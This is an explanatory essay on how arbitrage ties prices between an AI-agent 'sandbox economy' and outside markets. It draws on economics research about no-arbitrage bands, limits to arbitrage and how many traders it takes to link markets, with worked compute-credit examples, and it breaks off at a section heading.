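# Arbitrage between AI agent economies and outside markets: how prices in separated markets stay tied together

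## What it means for prices in two markets to be tied together

Arbitrage is the practice of buying something in one market and selling it, or an equivalent, at a higher price in another. In an example from *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, a research summary from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, an investor buys an ounce of gold in London for $100, sells it in New York for $150 and keeps the $50 difference. Buying gold in London raises its price there, and selling it in New York lowers the price there, so traders continue until the profit is gone. Economists call the end state the law of one price. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *The Law of One Price in Financial Markets*, state its strictest form: identical goods must have identical prices. Since moving goods costs money, the usable version is that identical goods sell at one price everywhere after accounting for the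 costs of moving them.

Arbitrage also bears on a newer kind of market, one whose traders are AI agents: programs built on AI models that pursue a goal for a person or a firm and can buy, sell and negotiate without approval at each step. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which such agents trade with one another. They define its permeability as the extent to which developments inside and outside the sandbox can influence each other. Low permeability would keep a crash among agents from spreading, but agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses for their work to have any value, so "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless." Tomašev and colleagues make an exception for sealed sandboxes that researchers build for safe experiments, and they suggest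 that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in one first. They think designers can influence permeability, for example by creating a separate currency for agents, though no single actor controls it. Without deliberate effort, they expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident.

Permeability in this sense covers more than prices, since fraud can cross a boundary too. But economists have worked out fairly exactly what it takes for prices in one market to influence prices in another, mostly by studying grain, currencies and shares.

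### The wedge and the no-arbitrage band

A compute credit, which is a prepaid claim on a fixed amount of computing time, might cost $10 in a sandbox economy and $8 outside. The markets are segmented, meaning that ordinary buyers and sellers in each cannot trade freely in the other, so an agent paying $10 in the sandbox cannot just buy the credit outside for $8. A few traders, however, can trade in both markets.

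Those traders will act on the $2 gap only if it exceeds the wedge, the full cost per unit of buying in one market and selling in the other. *Periodic Sequences of Arbitrage* (2011), a study of trade among four currencies, lists the reasons economists cite most often for why the same good sells at different prices, among them transaction costs, taxes, transport, trade barriers and the cost of searching for price differences. The wedge also includes delay and risk. If the wedge is $0.50, a trader who buys a credit at $8 and sells it at $10 makes $1.50. If the wedge is $2.50, the same trade loses $0.50, so nobody makes it.

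The no-arbitrage band is the range of price gaps smaller than the wedge. If crossing costs $0.50 in either direction and the outside price stays at $8, the sandbox price can be anywhere between $7.50 and $8.50 without giving anyone a reason to trade across. A wedge of $2.50 widens that range to $5.50 to $10.50. Obstfeld and Taylor (1997), in *Nonlinear Aspects of Goods-Market Arbitrage and Adjustment*, trace the idea to the economist Eli Heckscher, who wrote in 1916 of "commodity points", by analogy with the gold points that governed shipments of gold between countries under the gold standard. They add that the band can be wider than measurable shipping costs and tariffs would imply. A trader who must first spend money on setting up, for instance on a distribution network abroad, and who does not know whether the gap will last, will wait for a larger gap.

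McNew's *Spatial Market Integration* (1996) uses a standard model of trade between places to explain how trade links two markets' prices. Each market has an autarky price, the price it would have if it traded with nobody else. The further its actual price falls below that level, the more it buys from elsewhere. Traders move goods from the cheaper market to the more expensive one until the price gap equals the cost of moving them. If no goods move, the gap must be no larger than that cost.

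In the credits example, if we assume for simplicity that both markets respond equally strongly to price, a wedge of $0.50 leaves the outside price at (8 + 10 − 0.50)/2 = $8.75 and the sandbox price at $9.25. The gap shrinks from $2 to $0.50 and no further. Demand for credits inside the sandbox then rises enough to lift its autarky price from $10 to $11. The table gives the resulting prices, with the sandbox price first in each pair.

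| Wedge | Nobody able to cross | Traders able to cross | After the rise in sandbox demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10.00 and $8.00 | $9.25 and $8.75 | $9.75 and $9.25 |
| $2.50 | $10.00 and $8.00 | $10.00 and $8.00 | $10.75 and $8.25 |

In the $0.50 case, traders are already at the edge of the band, and the extra demand lifts both prices by $0.50. People outside pay more for credits because of the agents' extra demand, while the agents pay less than they would have without trade. In the $2.50 case, the first half of the shock raises only the sandbox price, because the gap is still smaller than the wedge. When the sandbox price reaches $10.50, the gap is $2.50, trade begins, and the rest of the shock is split evenly between the two prices. If the autarky price had risen by $0.40 instead of $1, the outside price would not have changed. The even split assumes that the two markets respond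 equally; if one is much deeper than the other, its price barely moves.

### Equal prices, joint movement and shared shocks

"Tied" can mean that two prices are equal, that they rise and fall together, or that a change in demand or supply in one market moves the price in the other. The credit example shows that these are separate facts. When the credit sells for $9.25 in one market and $8.75 in the other, the prices differ, but they move one for one and shocks pass fully between the markets. If the wedge is instead $2.50 and the credit happens to sell for $8 in both markets, the prices are equal, but demand inside the sandbox could raise the price there by more than $2 without affecting the price outside.

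McNew uses "integration" to mean only the passing of shocks between markets, which he distinguishes from the law of one price. In his model, a demand shock passes fully between markets that trade connects and not at all between markets that it doesn't. The connection can be indirect. If two regions both ship to a third, they share shocks even though nothing moves between them, and their prices differ by the difference in their shipping costs.

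Joint movement is the easiest meaning to see in price records, but it is the least reliable guide to the other two meanings. McNew and Fackler (1997), in *Testing Market Equilibrium*, point out that weather, inflation or similar public policies can move prices in several regions at once, whether or not anyone trades between them. Similarly, higher electricity prices would raise the price of compute credits both inside and outside a sandbox. Prices in connected markets can also move apart. If the wedge in the credit example rises from $0.50 to $1, the sandbox price rises from $9.25 to $9.50 and the outside price falls from $8.75 to $8.50.

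McNew and Fackler tested the usual statistical method on artificial prices generated from a trade model, so they knew in advance how the markets were connected. The method looks for cointegration, a stable long-run relationship between series that each drift without returning to a fixed level. They found that prices in an efficient, well-integrated market need not be cointegrated, and that the number of cointegrating relationships is a poor measure of how integrated markets are. This is partly because shipping costs can also drift, and partly because trade links between markets come and go as demand changes.

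This movement in and out of connection also affects how to interpret pass-through, the share of a price change in one market that appears in the other. McNew simulated three markets whose prices without trade averaged 100 in two markets and 105 in the third, once with a moving cost of 2 and once with a cost of 6. At average demand, the two cheaper markets shipped to the expensive one when the cost was 2, and none of them traded when it was 6. But demand varied at random, so at either cost each market was sometimes connected and sometimes not. The expected price in one market given the price in another therefore followed a curve, which was flatter at the higher moving cost. A measured pass-through of 40 percent can thus arise when price changes pass fully between two markets on some days and not at all on others.

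The Midwest flood of 1993 provided a real-world test by sharply raising the cost of moving corn along the Mississippi. McNew collected daily corn bids in St. Louis, Memphis and New Orleans from January 1992 to July 1994, and found that price shocks passed less fully between the three cities during the flood months of July and August. The flood also hurt the harvest, so shipping costs were not the only thing that changed, but the direction of the effect is consistent with the model's prediction for a rise in trading costs.

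Permeability, as Tomašev and colleagues define it, comes closest to the passing of shocks. They describe it as a matter of degree, whereas in the band model a single good at a given moment either transmits shocks or doesn't. The two descriptions are compatible for a sandbox with many goods, because goods at the edge of their bands transmit shocks fully, those well inside transmit none, and the permeability of the whole economy depends on the mix.

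### Conversion trades and convergence trades

The credit example has so far assumed that a trader can buy a credit outside the sandbox and deliver it inside. This is a conversion trade, in which the trader locks in a profit by delivering the thing bought or exchanging it for the thing sold. Lamont and Thaler give the example of American depositary receipts, which trade on American exchanges and are claims on foreign shares held in trust by a US institution. If a receipt costs more than the share behind it, a financial firm can buy shares in the home market, create new receipts against them and sell the receipts immediately.

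Some pairs of assets offer no such exchange. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on one group of companies, and a 1907 merger agreement gave Royal Dutch holders 60 percent of the cash flows and Shell holders 40 percent. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been 1.5 times Shell's. Lamont and Thaler report that the ratio was 30 percent too low in 1981 and more than 15 percent too high in 1996. A trader could only buy the cheap share, borrow and sell the expensive one, and wait for the gap to close, which did not have to happen by any set date. This is a convergence trade, and its profit depends on what other buyers and sellers do later.

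The textbook notion of arbitrage fits conversion much better. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) describe textbook arbitrage as needing no capital and carrying no risk, but argue that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and is typically risky. For the compute credits, the kind of trade available depends on whether the platform lets holders transfer outside credits into the sandbox. If it does, the wedge consists mostly of fees and delay, which a trader can work out beforehand. If it doesn't, a trader can only sell borrowed sandbox credits at $10, buy outside credits at $8 and hope the gap narrows. The wedge then includes the risk that the $2 gap grows to $4 before it shrinks. Two traders may judge that risk very differently, so the band no longer has a sharp edge.

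Laws can also block a trade that would in theory tie two prices together. In March 2000, the American receipts for shares of Infosys, an Indian technology company, cost 136 percent more than the shares in Bombay. Lamont and Thaler explain that official barriers kept Americans from buying the Bombay shares and converting them into new receipts.

### How fast a gap closes

Traders rarely close a gap at once. The usual measure of speed is the half-life, the time a price gap takes to shrink by half. Suppose that a gap keeps a fraction r of its size each period. After n periods it has shrunk to rⁿ times its starting size, and setting rⁿ equal to one half gives

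half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r).

When r = 0.9, the gap shrinks by a tenth each period and its half-life is −0.693/−0.105, or about 6.6 periods. The half-life rises steeply as r approaches 1, to 13.5 periods at r = 0.95 and 69 at r = 0.99. A half-life describes the process only if the gap shrinks steadily, and *Periodic Sequences of Arbitrage* finds that arbitrage can run in repeating cycles instead of settling smoothly on one price.

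In the model that Obstfeld and Taylor use, a gap inside the band moves at random, and a gap outside it shrinks toward the nearest edge, so only the part beyond the edge decays. With a wedge of $0.50, only $1.50 of the $2 gap between the credit prices is subject to arbitrage. If r = 0.9, this excess halves to $0.75 in about 6.6 periods, leaving a gap of $1.25. If the whole gap decayed at that rate, it would be $1.00 by then.

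This mistake grows over a long record. Obstfeld and Taylor generated 2,000 artificial observations of a price gap that had no pull inside its band and lost 10 percent of its excess per period outside it. About 55 percent of the observations fell outside the band. When they fitted the standard model, which has a single speed and no band, they got a decay of about 5 percent per period and a half-life of about 13 periods, twice the true half-life outside the band. Five hundred repetitions gave nearly the same result, with a median decay of 5.2 percent. The estimated decay was too slow because the model combined observations inside the band, where arbitrage has no effect, with those outside it.

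The same dilution can hide arbitrage altogether. Price gaps between countries persist so strongly that existing tests often cannot tell them from a random walk. *Testing for threshold regulation in presence of measurement error* (2020) proposes a test of the random walk against an alternative in which the gap drifts freely until it crosses a threshold and is then pulled back. A gap that seems to drift aimlessly may therefore come from two markets where traders reliably push it back, but only once it passes the threshold.

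## Theory of why price gaps last when traders can see them

Textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk, so a price gap wider than the wedge should not last. A single trader who noticed the gap could trade enough to close it.

Economists have explained lasting price gaps by modeling the limits on traders who could close them. In these models, traders need capital, which often belongs to other people, and the gap can widen before it closes. Lenders in one market may refuse to accept assets held in the other as collateral. Traders may not know when their rivals will act, and new money may take time to arrive.

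### A trader who is right and still has to sell

Shleifer and Vishny start with two futures contracts to deliver the same German government bonds on the same later date. One sells for DM240,000 in London and the other for DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt must deposit DM3,000 with one exchange and DM3,500 with the other. If both prices then move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the Frankfurt exchange demands DM5,000 straight away. The trade is still certain to make a profit if the trader can meet every such demand, but otherwise the trader must close the position at a loss.

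Borrowing makes this outcome more likely. In the compute credit example, suppose the sandbox platform blocks incoming transfers of credits, so only a convergence trade is possible. A trader with $3,000 sells borrowed sandbox credits at $10 and buys the same number outside at $8. A broker finances the position as long as the trader's own money stays at or above $1 per pair of credits. The gap widens from $2 to $3 before it closes completely, as the trader expected it to.

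| Pairs at the start | Trader's money at the $3 gap | Broker's minimum for all pairs | Pairs the trader can keep | Trader's money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | 1,500 | $6,000 |
| 2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 1,000 | $4,000 |
| 3,000 | $0 | $3,000 | 0 | $0 |

The broker would have allowed 3,000 pairs at the start, but a trader who held that many would have lost everything even though the forecast was correct. If the trader has E in money, the broker requires at least m per pair, and the gap widens by d, the trader can keep every pair only by holding at most E/(m + d) of them, here 3,000/(1 + 1) = 1,500. Nobody knows d in advance, so a careful trader stays well below the broker's limit. The threat of a forced sale therefore weakens arbitrage even when no forced sale happens. In a forced sale, the trader buys back sandbox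 credits and sells outside ones, which widens the gap further for everyone still holding the position.

### Investors who withdraw after a loss

In Shleifer and Vishny's account, most arbitrageurs are specialists who manage other people's money. Their investors see the results but do not understand the trades, partly because arbitrageurs keep their methods secret to prevent imitation. After a loss, investors may be unable to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad manager. They then have good reason to take money out, even when a wider price gap has made the trade more attractive.

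Their model has three dates and one asset, which is worth 1. Everyone learns this value at date 3, but before then some traders are too pessimistic. The price at each of the first two dates is

price = 1 − S + F,

where S measures the pessimism and F is the money that arbitrageurs spend on the asset. In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, S is 0.3 at date 1 and the arbitrageurs invest all of their 0.2, so the price is 0.90. At date 2 the pessimism deepens to 0.4. The arbitrageurs lose money, and for every 1 percent they lose, their funds shrink by 1.2 percent because some investors leave. The price falls to 0.76.

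A buyer at 0.90 would have earned 11 percent by date 3, and a buyer at 0.76 would earn 31 percent. Yet the arbitrageurs hold about 0.214 units of the asset at date 2, down from 0.222 at date 1. The price also becomes more sensitive to pessimism, and each further 0.01 of S lowers it by almost 0.014.

In this example, withdrawals cause only a small part of the price drop. If arbitrageurs could always restore their funds to 0.2, the date-2 price would be 0.80. If they bore their losses but no investor withdrew money, it would be 0.771, and withdrawals lower it to 0.764. The rest of the drop comes from the capital arbitrageurs lose, so the argument does not depend on withdrawals.

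Arbitrageurs can prepare for a wider gap by keeping some cash. In the example, they do so when the chance of deeper pessimism exceeds 35 percent. At 50 percent, they invest 0.174 instead of 0.2. This widens the date-1 gap by lowering the price to 0.874, but if pessimism deepens, the date-2 price is 0.777 and the gap is smaller than it would have been without the reserve.

Shleifer and Vishny consider the objections that withdrawals may come with a lag, that some hedge funds lock up investors' money for one to three years, and that some traders have resources that do not depend on recent results. They answer that lenders usually demand repayment as soon as the collateral no longer covers the loan, often before investors can leave, and that a boss who doubts a subordinate may close a losing position early. Their real-world example is commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991, when value investors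 bought as prices fell, lost most of the funds they managed as prices kept falling, and had to sell before the recovery. They give no figures for these funds, so the example illustrates the mechanism but not the size of its effect.

### Risk from other people's opinions

Lasting gaps do not require borrowed money or outside investors. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, assume only that arbitrageurs dislike risk and must sell before long. Two assets pay the same certain dividend r. Anyone can exchange a unit of the safe asset for one unit of goods at any time, so its price is always 1. The unsafe asset exists in a fixed quantity, and nobody can exchange it for anything except by selling it to another trader. A share μ of traders are "noise traders", who misjudge next period's price by a random amount ρ with mean ρ* and variance σ². The price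 of the unsafe asset is then

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²),

where γ measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The second term is today's swing in opinion and the third is the noise traders' average bias. The last is a discount that remains even when noise traders are right on average. It compensates holders for the risk that opinion will be worse when they have to sell. With r = 0.05, γ = 1, σ = 0.25 and a fifth of traders being noise traders, the discount is about 9 percent. Doubling their share quadruples it to about 36 percent, although the two assets still pay exactly the same.

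The result depends on traders having short horizons. A trader who never had to sell could buy the unsafe asset, sell the safe one short, keep the price difference and use the unsafe asset's dividends to pay those owed on the safe one. Traders with long but limited horizons bet more heavily than those with short ones, because they collect more dividends while they wait and have more chances to sell at a good price.

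De Long and colleagues apply the model to closed-end funds, which issue a fixed number of shares and invest the proceeds in other companies' stock. The portfolio is easy to value, yet fund shares often trade well below that value, and the discount varies. In 1973 the economist Burton Malkiel recommended buying funds at discounts of 20 to 30 percent, saying this would beat picking stocks unless the discount widened. When a fund announces that holders will be able to redeem their shares at portfolio value, the discount narrows sharply. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why someone doesn't break up a fund as soon as a discount appears.

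They also assume that swings in opinion affect many assets at once. If errors about small assets were unrelated, arbitrageurs could spread their money over many gaps and close them all. Shleifer and Vishny reject that reasoning because the arbitrageurs in their model specialise in a few trades and cannot diversify, so even isolated volatility deters them. A lasting gap in a single pair of assets, unrelated to the rest of the market, would support Shleifer and Vishny's view.

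### Separate accounts in segmented markets

In the credit example, one broker could see both halves of the trade and set gains against losses. *Equilibrium and welfare in markets with financially constrained arbitrageurs* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2002) models a market where this is impossible. Two assets have identical payoffs, but some investors can buy only the first and others only the second. Arbitrageurs can buy both, but they must keep a separate account for each and cannot use the assets in one as collateral for the other. Gromb and Vayanos give the example of hedge funds that sold British government bonds short through dealers who did not deal in German securities, so the funds could not offer their German bonds as collateral.

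An arbitrageur who buys x units of one asset and sells x units of the other must have enough wealth w to cover the worst loss on each account:

w ≥ 2x(δ − c).

Here δ is the most that one period's news can change the assets' expected payoff, and c is how far each price moves toward the other over the period. The gains on one account would cover the losses on the other, but the arbitrageur cannot use them in time.

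The size of the gap therefore depends on the arbitrageurs' combined wealth. Suppose that investors in one market want to sell 1,000 units, investors in the other want to buy 1,000, and δ is $1. If the arbitrageurs together have at least 2 × $1 × 1,000 = $2,000, they close the gap completely. If they have less, they trade as much as their wealth allows and earn a profit each period, which lets them trade more in the next. The gap narrows steadily but closes fully only on the final date, when the two assets pay out.

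Gromb and Vayanos also solve a version in which trading is almost continuous. If the final date is far away and arbitrageurs start with a tenth of the wealth they need, the solution implies that the gap takes about twice as long to halve at the start as near the end. A single half-life would describe such a gap badly, because arbitrage speeds up as arbitrageurs get richer.

This steady recovery assumes that the imbalance between the two groups of investors stays the same. If the imbalance can grow, the price gap can widen, and arbitrageurs then lose money just when they could use it best, so some hold back from the start. A loss on an unrelated trade would also reduce the wealth they have for arbitrage. Gromb and Vayanos show that competing arbitrageurs sometimes take too much risk, because each ignores how a later forced sale would move prices against the others. In those cases, smaller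 initial positions would leave everyone better off, including the ordinary investors.

### Waiting for rivals and for new money

Even traders with plenty of money may wait. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) studies arbitrageurs who learn of a mispricing one after another, pay a cost for holding a position and do not know when the others will act. In the credit example, suppose closing the $2 gap takes several traders' money and holding a pair of credits costs $0.10 a week. A trader who moves first makes $1.50 per pair if the others follow in five weeks, but loses $0.50 if they take twenty-five. The best time to enter is just before the others, so traders try to time the market, and the mispricing survives for a while even though many of them know of it.

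*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) uses a similar failure of coordination to explain how an overpriced asset can stay overpriced. A news event can set off a large correction even if it contains little information, because it helps traders coordinate when to sell.

Money from outside the market arrives slowly too. Darrell Duffie's 2010 paper *Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital* describes how a price typically reacts sharply to a sudden sale or purchase and then reverses over a longer period. The reversal takes time because some investors are inattentive and trading firms need time to raise capital.

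Shleifer and Vishny concede that the total capital available for arbitrage is enormous, so a defender of the textbook account can argue that enough of it will eventually arrive to close the gap. This argument is strongest when outsiders can check the trade and the gap lasts longer than it takes them to raise money. Shleifer and Vishny accept that profits from well-known mispricings may shrink as more investors learn of them, but they expect this to happen slowly.

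Arbitrageurs can also rebuild their capital without outside money. In *The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage*, Gromb and Vayanos model arbitrageurs whose losses make the remaining trades more profitable, so they gradually recover. But they need some capital left to do this, and the trader who held 3,000 pairs of credits has none. Outside money may not replace the lost capital either, since arbitrageurs who are experts in one market often lack the reputation to raise money for another. Gromb and Vayanos (2002) note that little new capital came in to correct prices when they diverged in the 1998 financial crisis.

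### Predictions for the size, duration and timing of gaps

These explanations can operate together, but each has its own implications for a price record.

| Reason the gap lasts | Size | Duration | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors withdraw after losses | Grows faster than the shock once arbitrageurs are fully invested | Until opinion recovers or traders with fresh money step in | Widest after recent losses on the same trade |
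| Noise-trader risk | Larger where opinion is more volatile, even if it is right on average | Indefinite while traders have short horizons | Narrows when someone announces a date for redemption |
| Separate margin accounts | Zero above a threshold of arbitrage wealth, larger as wealth falls below it | Shrinks as profits rebuild wealth | Widens when arbitrageurs lose money or lenders ask for more collateral |
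| Traders wait for one another | Can be large when money is plentiful | Short to medium run | Closes abruptly, sometimes on minor news |
| Slow-moving capital | Peaks right after a shock | Depends on how long investors take to notice and raise money | Sharp move followed by a slow reversal |

Price data alone often fit more than one row of the table. A gap that opens in a crisis and shrinks over three months is consistent with investors withdrawing, thin margin accounts or slow-moving capital. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know how much money the arbitrageurs had or when they lost it. The timing column gives the clearest comparisons. For example, announcing a redemption date gives arbitrageurs no new capital, so a gap that narrows on the announcement points toward noise-trader risk. In these models, arbitrageurs also compete, whereas a trader without rivals may leave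 part of the gap open on purpose.

### Limits that a conversion trade removes

If the platform lets holders transfer credits into the sandbox, most of these limits go away. A trader who can buy at $8, deliver and sell at $10 does not need the gap to close. If noise traders become more mistaken afterward, the trader has already been paid. De Long and colleagues make the same point about their unsafe asset: investors who suddenly gained the ability to turn it into the safe one would earn the whole discount at once. Each completed trade shows a profit, so the trader's investors have no interim loss to react to. Traders also have reason to hurry instead of waiting for rivals, because the first to convert get the widest gap.

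Capital still matters, but a trader can use the same money again after each delivery. With $8,000 and a one-day transfer, a trader can move about 28,000 credits into the sandbox in four weeks. With a two-week transfer, the same money moves 2,000. A longer transfer also leaves more time for the sandbox price to fall before the credits arrive. The trader could avoid that risk by selling borrowed sandbox credits at the start, but would have to pay to borrow them and keep a margin account, as in a convergence trade, though here the trader knows roughly when the position will end.

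A price gap can also last when a platform allows transfers in only one direction. If credits can enter the sandbox but cannot leave it, the sandbox price cannot stay far above the outside price, because traders would bring credits in. It can stay far below, because nobody can take the cheap credits out. Narrowing that gap then depends on traders who have to wait for the prices to converge.

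## Theory of how many traders it takes to tie two markets together

One trader who can transfer outside credits into the sandbox may be enough, in theory, to keep the two prices together. Philip Dybvig and Stephen Ross made the general argument in 1987, in a passage that appears in *Arbitrage and Equilibrium*. A competitive agent who prefers more to less would want to repeat a riskless profitable trade without limit, so in principle "absence of arbitrage follows from individual rationality of a single agent."

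For a sandbox economy, this would mean that a single AI agent with access to both sides undoes the separation between them. This holds only if the agent notices the price gap, has permission to trade on both sides, has enough capital and pursues the profit. The agent must also gain by closing the gap, and an agent with no rivals does not.

### Noticing the gap, getting access and pursuing the profit

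Noticing a price gap between markets costs money. Zigrand (1999), in *Arbitrage and Endogenous Market Integration*, describes trading firms that buy exchange seats, computers and telecommunication equipment to watch prices continuously, and treats these purchases as a fixed cost of entry. An AI agent can easily compare two posted prices, but establishing that a sandbox credit buys the same computing time as an outside credit may take more work.

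Permission often limits how many traders can tie two markets together. Rahi and Zigrand (2007), in *Strategic Financial Innovation in Segmented Markets*, give the example of exchange-traded funds, whose shares represent a basket of other shares. Only "authorized participants", typically large brokers or specialists, can swap fund shares for the basket and back. Everyone else has to bet that the prices will converge. A sandbox platform could similarly restrict transfers to a few approved agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that AI agents still lack the identity and registration systems that people and firms rely on to make contracts, and suggest that regulators may confine some agents to approved platforms.

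Not every agent pursues trading profits. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served, and cannot be sure what the agents are optimizing. They also cite tests in which almost all the language models did barely better than guessing on profit-maximization problems, though they warn that such findings may not hold for models later than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. An agent with no interest in arbitrage can still narrow the price gap by buying credits for its own use wherever they are cheaper, but its effect is limited by the number of credits it needs.

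### A lone trader closes half of what it could

So far the credit example has assumed that trade moves the price equally in both markets. Suppose instead that the outside market is four times as deep, meaning it takes four times as much trade to move its price by the same amount. Agents use up their credits and buy new ones every day. Every 1,000 credits that traders deliver to the sandbox in a day lower the price there by $0.04, and every 1,000 they buy outside raise the outside price by $0.01. The wedge is still $0.50.

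If traders move Q thousand credits a day, the gap is 2 − 0.05Q dollars, and the profit on each credit after the wedge is 1.50 − 0.05Q. When many traders compete, each is too small to affect the price and keeps trading as long as another credit earns a profit. Together they move 30,000 credits a day, which leaves the sandbox price at $8.80 and the outside price at $8.30.

A lone trader knows that its own trades move both prices. Its daily profit, in thousands of dollars, is

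Q × (1.50 − 0.05Q),

which is highest at Q = 15. The trader moves 15,000 credits, leaves the prices at $9.40 and $8.15, and earns $11,250 a day. Another 1,000 credits would bring in $700 but cut the profit on the first 15,000 by $0.05 each, or $750 in total. If the trader went on to 30,000 credits, it would earn nothing.

The single-agent argument therefore depends on the agent being competitive. Dybvig and Ross have in mind an agent that takes prices as given, which is reasonable for one trader among many but not for the only trader. Rahi and Zigrand (2014), in *Walrasian Foundations for Equilibria in Segmented Markets*, do model a single arbitrageur who takes prices as given and removes every gap, but they describe him as representing a continuum of identical arbitrageurs.

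Most real cases probably lie between one trader and a continuum. According to *Dynamic Strategic Arbitrage* (2012), a few large arbitrageurs who recognize their price impact dominate many arbitrage strategies. Economists often model such traders as Cournot competitors, each of whom chooses a quantity while taking the others' quantities as given. If a trader's rivals together move R thousand credits, its own best quantity is (30 − R)/2 thousand. When all n traders solve the same problem, each moves 30/(n + 1) thousand and together they move

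30n/(n + 1) thousand credits a day,

which leaves a gap of 0.50 + 1.50/(n + 1) dollars. A second trader raises the total because each now bears only half of the damage that an extra credit does to profits.

The table gives the results and shows what happens when demand in the sandbox rises enough to lift its no-trade price from $10 to $11.

| Traders | Credits moved per day | Sandbox and outside price | Gap | Rise in sandbox price after the shock | Rise in outside price after the shock |
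|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited to 10,000 credits | 10,000 | $9.60 and $8.10 | $1.50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 1 | 15,000 | $9.40 and $8.15 | $1.25 | $0.60 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 20,000 | $9.20 and $8.20 | $1.00 | $0.47 | $0.13 |
| 4 | 24,000 | $9.04 and $8.24 | $0.80 | $0.36 | $0.16 |
| 9 | 27,000 | $8.92 and $8.27 | $0.65 | $0.28 | $0.18 |
| Many | 30,000 | $8.80 and $8.30 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

One agent is enough to connect the two markets. It narrows the gap between their prices and passes half as much of the shock to the outside price as many competing traders would. But the gap stays larger than the wedge, and the shock widens it from $1.25 to $1.75. Adding a few rivals removes most of the gap in excess of the wedge and most of the widening.

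Rahi and Zigrand (2007) prove the same rule for any number of exchanges and assets, with no cost of crossing. With N arbitrageurs, the price on each exchange is 1/(N + 1) of its no-trade price plus N/(N + 1) of the arbitrageurs' own valuation. Total arbitrage profit shrinks toward zero as N grows, so they conclude that arbitrage hedge funds cannot count as a separate asset class like stocks or bonds. The exact fractions come from assuming straight-line demand curves.

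### Position limits

The trader in the table's top row can move only 10,000 credits a day, either because of a platform rule or because it has $81,000 to spend. It was already at this limit before the shock, so it buys no more outside credits when the sandbox price rises, and the shock doesn't reach the outside market. The sandbox still receives 10,000 outside credits every day, so a steady flow of goods between two markets doesn't guarantee that a shock in one will affect the other.

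A limit matters only if it is lower than the amount traders want to move. A limit of 20,000 credits a day would cut a competitive crowd's trade by a third but would not affect a lone trader who prefers to move 15,000. After the shock, the lone trader would like to move 25,000 but has to stop at 20,000, so the outside price rises by $0.05 instead of $0.10. *Arbitrage with Financial Constraints and Market Power* (Fardeau, 2020) obtains a related result in a richer model. A loss of arbitrage capital always makes markets less liquid when arbitrageurs compete, but not always when they have market power.

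If the platform sets the limit per trader, adding traders also loosens it. Five traders with a limit of 5,000 credits each move 25,000 in total, the same as they would without a limit, but they cannot respond to the shock. Ten traders with the same limit want to move only about 4,500 each even after the shock, so the limit never affects them.

### Why a deep market barely moves

Even with many competing traders, a $1 shock in the sandbox raises the outside price by only $0.20. Traders respond by moving another 20,000 credits a day into the sandbox, which lowers the sandbox price by $0.80 and raises the outside price by $0.20. The outside price changes less because buyers and sellers there adjust more easily to the change in supply.

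Rahi and Zigrand express this as a weighted average. When arbitrageurs are numerous and crossing costs nothing, the common price is the average of the exchanges' no-trade prices, weighted by each exchange's share of total depth. Here the outside market has four-fifths of the depth, so the common price would be 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $10 = $8.40. The sandbox's weight of 0.2 is also the share of a sandbox shock that reaches the outside price. A $1 rise in the outside no-trade price raises the sandbox price by $0.80 when many traders compete and by $0.40 when there is only one.

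If the outside market were ten times deeper still, so that buying 1,000 credits raised its price by only $0.001, the $1 shock would raise the outside price by about 2.4 cents with many competing traders and 1.2 cents with one. The sandbox price would rise by 2.4 cents with many traders and 51 cents with one. A small response outside is therefore poor evidence that the two markets are separate, and the price in the shallower market is far more informative.

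Tomašev and colleagues say that the sandbox's insulation depends partly on how much of all economic activity comes to run through it. The same weights can be used to quantify this effect. If the sandbox grew to be as deep as the outside market in the original example, its weight would rise to one half, and competing traders would pass $0.50 of each $1 sandbox shock to the outside price.

### Holding back for good or only for a while

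The Cournot calculation assumes that all credits delivered on a given day sell at the same price and that demand resets each day, so the lone trader leaves the same gap open every day. These assumptions don't fit assets that people buy and keep.

*Gradual Arbitrage* (Oehmke 2009) models two assets with equal expected payouts at a final date. Each local investor can buy only one of them, while arbitrageurs shift their holdings from the expensive asset to the cheap one. Arbitrageurs' total holdings have a lasting effect on prices, and trading quickly adds temporary price pressure that costs them money. A lone arbitrageur spreads its trades evenly over time to keep this pressure low, so the price gap shrinks linearly. When several arbitrageurs compete, each wants to trade before the others narrow the gap, so it shrinks fastest at the start. Under perfect competition, the gap closes immediately.

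With the parameter values in Oehmke's illustrations, the formulas imply that a lone arbitrageur closes half of the gap by midway to the final date, while three arbitrageurs close 96 percent. By the final date, the lone arbitrageur has closed about 92 percent, far more than the half it would close in the credit example. It earns the gap that exists at the time of each trade, so later trades do not reduce the profit on earlier ones. The local investors in this model respond only to the current price. If they expected the expensive asset to keep getting cheaper, some would wait to buy, and the arbitrageur would gain less from selling gradually.

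Which result applies depends on the good. Compute credits that agents use up daily are closer to the Cournot case, in which a lack of competition among traders leaves a lasting price gap, while tokens that agents hold for months are closer to Oehmke's case, in which the same lack of competition mainly makes the gap close more slowly.

### Entry costs and copied agents

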